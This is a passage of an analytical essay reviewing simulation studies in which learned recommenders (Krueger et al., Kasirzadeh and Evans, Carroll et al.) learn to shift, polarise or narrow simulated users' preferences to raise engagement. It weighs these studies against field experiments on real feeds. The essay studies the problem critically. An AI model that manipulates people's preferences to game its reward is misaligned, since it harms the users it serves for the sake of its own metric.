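Kasirzadeh and Evans report results only for γ at 0.999. A run at 0 would be useful, but several runs at intermediate values would be better, because one can calculate where the behaviour should stop. For the strong-left reader, the extra clicks that follow an opening right-wing article outweigh the immediate loss of clicks only if γ is above about 0.944, and for the moderate-left reader the threshold is about 0.933. At 0.9, the polarising phase should therefore disappear for all four partisans, even though the recommender would still be planning several steps ahead. If it didn't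 disappear, those right-wing articles would need another explanation, such as imperfect training.

The news site has no single number for the horizon. Each round of PBT replaces only four of the 20 recommenders and the others normally keep their audiences, so a recommender can still benefit from articles it showed many rounds earlier. Context swapping interrupts this by moving recommenders between audiences, but each one returns to the same audience every 20 steps. The shift under PBT did not noticeably shrink with swapping. The experimenters could remove this benefit completely by resetting every audience after each round. A user type's loyalty can rise by at most about 0.3 in ten visits, which would raise its share of the traffic from 10% to 13% and leave PBT very little to select for.

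Of the three groups, only Krueger and colleagues compared learners in the same environment, training recommenders on the news site with and without PBT. The other two groups made the reward for manipulation easy to find. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest trying deep Q-learning in future work, and running it on their five readers would show whether a more realistic learner finds the same strategy. Carroll and colleagues could give the recommender only the slates and choices, without the ideal estimates of users' tastes, which might be too little information for it to find the same policy.

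### How much depends on the settings?

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern for other settings as long as the audience started out nearly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. Both conditions are fairly restrictive.

An uneven start leaves less of a shift to observe. If ten user types start with equal shares of visits and the audience collapses to one of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting shares is about 2.3. If that type starts with 90% of the visits, the divergence is only about 0.1. The audience ends up just as uniform, but PBT has little room to make a difference.

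The speed condition matters because the prediction task changes when users' interests change. Swapping the two rates would make interests change at 0.03 and loyalty at 0.003. A user type that starts equally interested in everything and sees politics on each of 100 visits would then end up interested in almost nothing else, but its share of the traffic would rise only from 10% to about 13%. With the published rates, its share rises to 29% and its interests change only moderately.

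Krueger and colleagues point out that when the audience changes, the network only has to be accurate about a wider range of users, but when users' interests change, it has to revise its predictions. They conjecture that interests must change smoothly enough for the outer loop to be pushed towards exploiting the incentive to manipulate.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not all real settings will be like this. Their single cohort of users started about 50° from the less profitable attractor and 140° from the more profitable one, so the recommender had a lot to gain by moving them to the more profitable one. Users who started near 270° would already be close to it. Starting users all around the circle would show how often the incentive matters.

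In the partisan simulation, a small error in the assumed polarisation factor could turn a large incentive to manipulate into none. For the strong-left reader, the best plan that opens with right-wing articles and then switches gains nothing if the factor is below about 1.026. It gains about 1% more clicks at 1.03, 7% at 1.04, 23% at 1.055 and 50% at 1.10. These figures assume that the recommender knows from the start which side she is on.

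*Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) recommends that simulation studies map such "response curves" instead of reporting one point. Where real people fall on the curve may not yet be known, but if later research finds out, the simulation will already show what to expect there. If a result barely changes across plausible assumptions, simulating users exactly matters less.

Repeating a run with new random numbers only shows how much results vary by chance. The three studies handled this well by repeating their trials or test sessions many times. For instance, Carroll and colleagues' standard errors are all below 0.1.

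But *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes this from "simulation parameter uncertainty", doubt about which settings best match the world. Tuning a simulation to real logs can reduce that doubt but not eliminate it. None of the three groups tuned their simulated users to logs, so their small error bars don't measure this uncertainty.

### What the simulations leave out

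Some assumptions aren't settings that an experimenter can adjust. Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, warns that simple changes to the choice model may drastically alter results. In the standard models, a user's choice depends partly on taste and partly on chance. Giving taste too much weight removes the randomness, while giving it too little makes choices entirely random. On the circle, β sets this balance, and the incentive comes entirely from varying β.

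Chaney also argues that simulations overstate a recommender's influence if the simulated users have no other way to find content. Real people search, follow links from friends, or leave. Chaney cites an estimate, based on Bing and Amazon data, that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations.

None of the three environments gives users another source of content. Adding other sources could dilute the recommender's effect and also remove its incentive to polarise users. If the strong-left reader saw twelve right-wing articles elsewhere before her session, the polarisation rule would already have taken her to the cap of 75% at the average factor, and the recommender would have no incentive to polarise her further.

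Kasirzadeh and Evans plan to simulate longer sessions and readers whose preferences also change for reasons other than the recommendations. Longer sessions would strengthen the incentive to manipulate, because the recommender would have more time to benefit from a polarised reader. Outside changes could weaken the incentive, either by polarising readers without the recommender or by reversing the polarisation it causes.

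### If the profit is built in, what does finding it prove?

All three groups designed simulated users whom a recommender could change to increase its reward, and then found that a learning algorithm changed them. A sceptic could call this circular because the groups built in the opportunity themselves. Reinforcement learning is a method for finding ways to increase reward, so the experiment would show only that the method works. Ekstrand raises a related worry that an experiment on synthetic data may test only whether a recommender can recover the settings of the program that generated the data.

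The sceptic could add that simulations built on different rules reach different conclusions. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four simulations of filter bubbles. Two suggest that recommenders make users or their choices too similar, while the other two point to users' own preferences and behaviour as the cause. But the four define similarity differently, and they differ in so many other ways that nobody can tell which assumption is responsible for the different results.

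A single definition can change a simulation's result. When Winecoff and colleagues replicated a 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, they initially paired similar users by their true preferences, while the original had paired them by the algorithm's estimates of those preferences. The difference was one line of code out of hundreds. In the original, every recommender made users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would. With the changed line, two standard recommenders and a random one made it less alike than the ideal recommender did.

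Winecoff and colleagues called for shared definitions and tools, but the field has no standard platform. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists five simulation environments that researchers have used.

The reply to the charge of circularity depends on what the simulation is for. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two famous models. The first is a working model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam, and calibrated with measurements from the bay. It suggested that the dam wouldn't improve the water supply and would cause ecological disaster downstream. The model had to resemble the real bay for this prediction to have any value.

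Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods shows that one preference held by individuals is enough to produce segregation across a whole neighbourhood, even though the model doesn't resemble any real city. Winecoff and colleagues compare this kind of simulation to a laboratory experiment, where realism can make it harder to isolate a cause.

The three safety studies are much closer to Schelling's model than to the bay. But Schelling's rules are about individual moves, and segregation emerges from them. The reply is therefore stronger the more each study's result goes beyond what its rules already specified.

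*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between two uses of a simulator. A simulator can serve as a basic check, like a software test, that a learning method finds the available reward. For this purpose, it need not represent real users accurately. A company could also use a simulator to choose which recommender to deploy, but then it would have to show that the simulator is faithful enough.

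Simulations that reward a recommender for manipulating users are useful for comparing algorithms and testing detectors or remedies. Researchers know in advance that the incentive exists, so they can see which algorithms respond to it and whether a detector or remedy works.

#### Krueger and colleagues

The reply works best for the unit tests. The same gain was available with or without PBT, but learners almost never took it without PBT and often did with it. No one could have predicted that difference from the reward table alone. Krueger and colleagues likewise claim that although the news site's audience shifts by construction, meta-learning can make it shift faster or further.

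The news site is weaker evidence for this claim, because PBT also speeds up learning, which can increase the shift without any exploitation. The site has been more useful for testing remedies. Context swapping passed the unit tests but failed on the news site, so it evidently doesn't work everywhere the incentive exists. Farquhar and colleagues tested their own remedy on a modified version of the site and found that it removes only part of the drift.

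However, a test with a known answer is reliable only if its program is correct. *T-RECS* warns that simulations can fail without any obvious error while they run. The accuracies reported for the news site are higher than its printed equations allow, so anyone who rebuilds the site from those equations may get a different answer.

#### Kasirzadeh and Evans

The objection is strongest for Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. They chose tabular Q-learning because it should find the best policy, so the experiment mostly tests whether the best policy involves polarising readers, which can also be worked out with simple arithmetic.

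Still, the arithmetic treats the reader's type as known. The trained recommender had to infer it from six counts, and it learned to push left-wing and right-wing readers in opposite directions. It also learned much the same strategy each time it was retrained, although a simple rule earned about as many clicks. These results were not built into the design of the simulated readers.

The simulation could be useful for testing remedies, although the researchers didn't try one. If somebody trained a second recommender on simulated readers whose preferences don't change in response to articles, a good detector should flag how the original recommender treats partisans, and a good remedy should bring the two recommenders' policies closer together.

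#### Carroll and colleagues

The sceptic is right about the extra engagement that the long-horizon recommender earned, as Carroll and colleagues more or less concede when they explain how they chose the set-up. But their main results concern whether a model trained on logs could predict a shift in preferences and whether a penalty could reduce it. They needed a shift of known size to test both.

Because the simulated users' true preferences were known, it was possible to see how badly the learned model underestimated the most manipulative recommender. With real users, a company could have compared predicted clicks with actual clicks after deployment, but it could not have checked the estimated preferences against the true ones. The preference shift under the myopic recommender was also informative, because nothing in its training rewarded causing one.

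Success in this environment is harder to interpret than failure. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) cautions that doing well in simulation doesn't establish that a system would do well in the real world, though simulations can catch many problems before deployment. The learned model had the true choice model, training data close to the random baseline, and users who all started in the same region. If it underestimates a large shift even with these advantages, a company should expect trouble with real customers. The penalty's success shows only that it can work for one cohort. Rerunning the test with users who start at 220°, where the natural drift probably leads to the more profitable attractor, would show whether the penalty still restrains the recommender when the baseline itself moves in the profitable direction.

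## Do real people change as the simulated users do?

The rules that change the simulated users all come from research on people. Krueger and colleagues started from the illusory truth effect, Kasirzadeh and Evans from an experiment on political backlash, and Carroll and colleagues from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Each group had to add something to its source, and that addition is what lets a recommender benefit from changing its users.

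### Does seeing a headline again make it more interesting?

On the news site, the simulated users become more interested in whatever the recommender puts on top. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, and infer that people will presumably be more interested in such stories later.

The evidence for the first half is good. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) showed people actual fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. This held even for headlines that carried a fact-checking warning or clashed with the reader's politics.

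The second half is a guess. In the first of the three experiments, 409 people rated how interesting half of a set of statements were, spent about two minutes on unrelated questions, and then rated the accuracy of the whole set. Repetition made obscure trivia seem more accurate, whether true or false, but not absurd claims such as the earth being a perfect square. People rated interest only once, before any repetition, so the experiment can't show whether repetition makes a statement more interesting. It also repeated the same statements, whereas the news site raises interest in a whole type of article.

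The effect also depends on what readers are doing when they first see a headline. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, ran two experiments with 575 people in total. People found headlines more accurate the second time if they had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not if they had first rated how truthful the headlines were.

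A change in belief may not change behaviour either. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 for people who had seen them once. Their intentions to get vaccinated showed no corresponding change. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes an experiment by Effron and Raj that comes closest to supporting the news site's assumption. People thought it less wrong to share a headline labelled as false after seeing it up to four times, even when they didn't believe it. Sharing is a form of engagement, so repetition might increase engagement without changing what people believe.

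A different effect fits the news site better. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, point to a review of 200 studies of it. In one experiment with pictures of made-up products, each extra viewing of a product shape raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. Curmei and colleagues write the effect as

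new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

where γ is now the speed of change, not the discount factor. The news site's rule does nearly the same thing, because adding a little to one interest and rescaling all ten turns the user's interests towards the top article. Krueger and colleagues in effect programmed mere exposure and cited the illusory truth effect for it.

### Do opposing views push people further apart?

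Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on a field experiment and a later book by its lead researcher. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment. The researchers recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side.

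Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the experiment, and Bail and colleagues combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't (p = 0.008). Democrats who received it became 0.02 points more liberal than those who didn't, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45).

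The simulation gives left-wing and right-wing readers the same reaction. The experiment doesn't support that, but it doesn't firmly establish a difference between the parties either. Based on the published statistics, the gap between the two reactions is about 0.10 points with a standard error of about 0.05, which is borderline significant. If only Republicans react, the simulated recommender should learn to polarise right-wing readers and treat left-wing readers much like the centrist, whom it can't change.

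In the simulation, the effect also builds up with every article. Bail and colleagues report larger effects for people who paid more attention, up to 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. This is mostly not evidence that more exposure has more effect, because their method attributes the whole group's change to the people who complied. Of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group, 53 answered everything correctly, and dividing the group's 0.12-point change by 53/316 gives about 0.7, close to the reported figure. A stricter definition of compliance would produce a larger estimate even if extra messages had no effect.

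The speed of change may also differ. The accounts posted roughly 720 messages over the month, though many participants didn't follow them or read everything. In the simulation, twelve opposing articles raise the strong-left reader's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, at the average polarisation factor. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns opinions on policy and the other concerns clicks. That difference is also a problem for the rule, since somebody can become more conservative on immigration without reading more conservative news.

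Bail and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't identify what caused the backlash, and that they couldn't rule out that Republicans had reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. They also said that people might have ignored the messages without payment.

Later evidence is mostly against a general backlash. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the opposing side reduced hostility between the parties. The results may differ because the Facebook experiment used news outlets, while the Twitter one used politicians and other opinion leaders. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People tended to move a little in the direction of the information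 they received.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call their rule greatly simplified and suggest that future simulations follow the observed effects on people more closely. Their argument requires only some effect that a recommender could use. But the strategy their recommender learned, showing users opposing views to harden their own, depends on a reaction that most people don't seem to have.

### Do people choose what to want?

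Bernheim and colleagues' *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, which Carroll and colleagues adapted for the users on their circle, is a work of economic theory. The main evidence for it is that it can explain many familiar patterns, such as conformism and "sour grapes", the tendency to like things less when they are out of reach. But a theory can explain sour grapes and still be wrong about how a person's taste in videos develops.

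Curmei and colleagues similarly complain that Carroll and colleagues don't discuss whether this way of forming preferences is relevant to people using a recommender. Curmei's group would have liked an explicit psychological model, which could show when such users behave as the mere exposure effect predicts.

Carroll and colleagues changed the theory mainly by adding beliefs about future feeds. They cite research on availability bias for the general idea, but the exact formula, which turns a slate with 60% sport into an expectation of 77%, is their own. This part has the least evidence behind it, and the recommender can steer users only through these expectations.

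A researcher could also check this fairly easily by showing people a feed with 60% sport, asking what share of sport they expect tomorrow, and seeing whether the answers are nearer to 60% or 77%. If people don't exaggerate the share, narrow slates should influence them less than they influence the simulated users. If people think the feed doesn't indicate what will be available tomorrow, the recommender can't steer them this way at all.

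A paper that Carroll and colleagues cite raises another doubt. In it, Dan Ariely and Michael Norton argue that people work out what they like partly from what they have already done. On the circle, a user's pick has no effect on what she wants next. If people do learn their tastes from their own choices, then to change those tastes a recommender would have to get them to choose something, not just show it to them.

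Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their results would apply to real users, whose preferences probably also depend on beliefs about the world. Their method for estimating preferences doesn't assume the simulation's rule for how preferences change, so it could still work if that rule is wrong. But the finding that a recommender gains by moving users' preferences to 270° might not hold.

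### What if people get bored?

None of the three environments includes boredom, although it is easy to produce in a laboratory. Curmei and colleagues give several examples of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to fade back to a normal level. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song. People who looked at a painting for three periods of 15 seconds liked it about 12 points less by the end. These exposures were short, so they may be weak evidence of how people respond to months of recommendations.

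Curmei and colleagues model this as a steady pull towards a fixed baseline preference, whatever the recommender shows. That doesn't quite match their examples. Someone who tires of a song after a minute is tired of that song in particular, so playing a different one would presumably help.

Their third rule comes from operant conditioning, in which people repeat what turns out well and avoid what doesn't. A user's taste moves towards an item that is better than she expected and away from one that is worse. (The printed formula subtracts the two ratings in the wrong order, so it would do the opposite.) If a recommender always shows her the item it expects her to like most, she is pleasantly surprised at first, and her liking grows. Her expectations then rise until the item slightly disappoints her, and she begins to turn against it. The recommender keeps showing it, each showing disappoints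 her more, and she ends up with almost no preference for anything. Eventually something else happens to surprise her and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence for such cycles in psychology, and they propose looking for them in data from real services.

The choice of rule can reverse which policy is profitable. Take the reader from the first section, who starts out clicking on 50% of dry articles and 30% of sensational ones. There, only sensational news grew on her, by ten percentage points per article up to 90%. Two other rules are just as simple. Under the second, both kinds of article grow on her at that rate. Under the third, each article makes her ten points less likely to click on its own kind, and she recovers ten points, up to her starting level, whenever she sees the other kind. These are the expected clicks over ten articles:

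| How articles change her | Dry every time | Sensational every time | Alternating, dry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sensational news grows on her | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Both kinds grow on her | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| She tires of whatever she sees | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The recommender had an incentive to show her sensational news only because her taste for dry news couldn't grow. The mere-exposure effect doesn't justify treating the two kinds of news differently. If the effect applies to both, the recommender does best by starting with what she already likes. If she gets bored, variety is the best of these policies.

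With mere exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could polarise a reader without doing what they call user tampering. Suppose every article made a reader 5.5% more likely to click on the next one from the same source, with the same cap of 75%. Showing the strong-left reader left-wing articles from the start would then get about 20 clicks in 30 recommendations, up from 12 if her tastes were fixed. She would end up at the cap, as polarised as the simulation allows. But the recommender would gain nothing from a phase of right-wing articles, and a myopic recommender would also show her left-wing articles once it had learned her tastes. By their definition, showing her left-wing articles wouldn't be user tampering, because it would also be the best policy if articles had no effect on her.

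Profitable manipulation doesn't have to narrow people's tastes, either. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender for simulated mere-exposure users that shows them only items in the direction their tastes are already moving, which leads them repeatedly around the range of content. It beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the variety of items consumed because it kept changing what users wanted. When users' tastes were fixed, it did worse than the standard recommender. A company that checked only for narrowing would have rated this recommender highly and missed the manipulation.

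### What happens when researchers change real feeds?

Laboratory effects may be too small or too brief to matter in a working feed. Meta and outside academics ran the largest tests, on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each service and showed a minority of them the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, these users spent much less time on both services, but the researchers found no significant change in their polarisation or political knowledge.

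That drop in time is some of the best evidence for any rule in the three simulations. Simulated visitors to the news site come back more often when the recommender shows them what interests them, and real people seem to do much the same. The experiment provides no such evidence for the other half of the news site simulation, in which recommendations change visitors' interests.

In a companion study of some 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for roughly 7,000 of them. This also exposed those users to more content from the other side. Their attitudes didn't measurably change in either direction, which is further evidence against a general backlash.

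These results have limits. Three months is short compared with years of use, and everyone in the experiments had already used the ordinary feed. The comparison feed was also not quite the normal one. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its standard ranking around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the feed.

Results for YouTube look similar so far. In a study published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues built their own video site with YouTube content and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced recommendations or ones slanted towards one side. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

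Experiments on X have found clearer effects. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, which required no cooperation from the company, to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party either up or down. People felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party, on a 100-point scale, when these posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up. The effect was similar for both parties.

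In an experiment reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched it off didn't move back. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may also help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, since those users had spent years with an algorithm before the researchers switched it off.

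There is less evidence about changes in tastes than about changes in attitudes. David Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users, some of whom got podcast recommendations based on the music they played, while others got popular podcasts. The personalized recommendations increased podcast listening by 29% and made each person's listening about 12% less varied. They also changed what people played from parts of the app outside the experiment. A shift in tastes could explain this, but people may just have gone back to shows they had discovered through the recommendations.

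Recommendations can change people a little, at least sometimes. The changes in opinion are far smaller than those in the simulations, and they don't follow one general rule.

### Has any real recommender learned to seek these effects?

A feed can change people even if its training never rewarded the change. Smitha Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents. Together with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, this suggests that even a myopic system would show more hostile posts because people respond to them, and that readers would then come to dislike the other side.

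To show that a recommender had learned to seek changes in users' preferences, researchers would need evidence that it gives up immediate responses to change users for later. They could compare a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one on randomly chosen users and survey both groups about what they want. None of the field experiments above made that comparison.

In a 2024 study of YouTube, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then followed YouTube's recommendations, while others copied what the person had gone on to watch. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices did. If YouTube had learned to make such viewers more extreme, one would expect the recommendations to lead to more partisan viewing. But the automated accounts had no opinions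 to change, and a recommender could learn to shift preferences that have nothing to do with politics.

The closest thing to an admission is a talk by Minmin Chen, a Google researcher who had worked on a long-horizon recommender for YouTube. Kevin Roose reported on the talk in the *New York Times* in 2019. The recommender used REINFORCE, the algorithm from Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test. Chen said that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1% and could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. A YouTube spokesman told Roose that it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos. Both descriptions could be true. Introducing people to new subjects is a normal part of a recommender's job, and the talk included no evidence that the system preferred users whose tastes had changed.

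Advertising provides a clearer case, in which people do the learning. Henning Hohnhold and colleagues described in 2015 how Google had measured whether the advertisements people see change their willingness to click on later ones. Google showed groups of users different advertisements for a long period, then showed everybody the same ones and compared the clicks. People who had seen poor advertisements had learned to ignore advertising. Google found that such lasting changes in its users affected revenue, so it gave quality more weight and halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search to produce more profitable changes. The result was probably better for users as well.

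The small effects in the field experiments don't rule out an algorithm learning something similar by itself. On a site where people click on 4% of what they see, it takes roughly 600,000 recommendations in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise of a tenth of a percentage point, if the responses are independent. A large service makes that many very quickly. It is harder to work out which of the thousands of items somebody saw over several months caused the rise. Hohnhold and colleagues could identify the cause because they had kept the groups separate from the start, but a recommender that learns from ordinary logs has to work it out afterwards.
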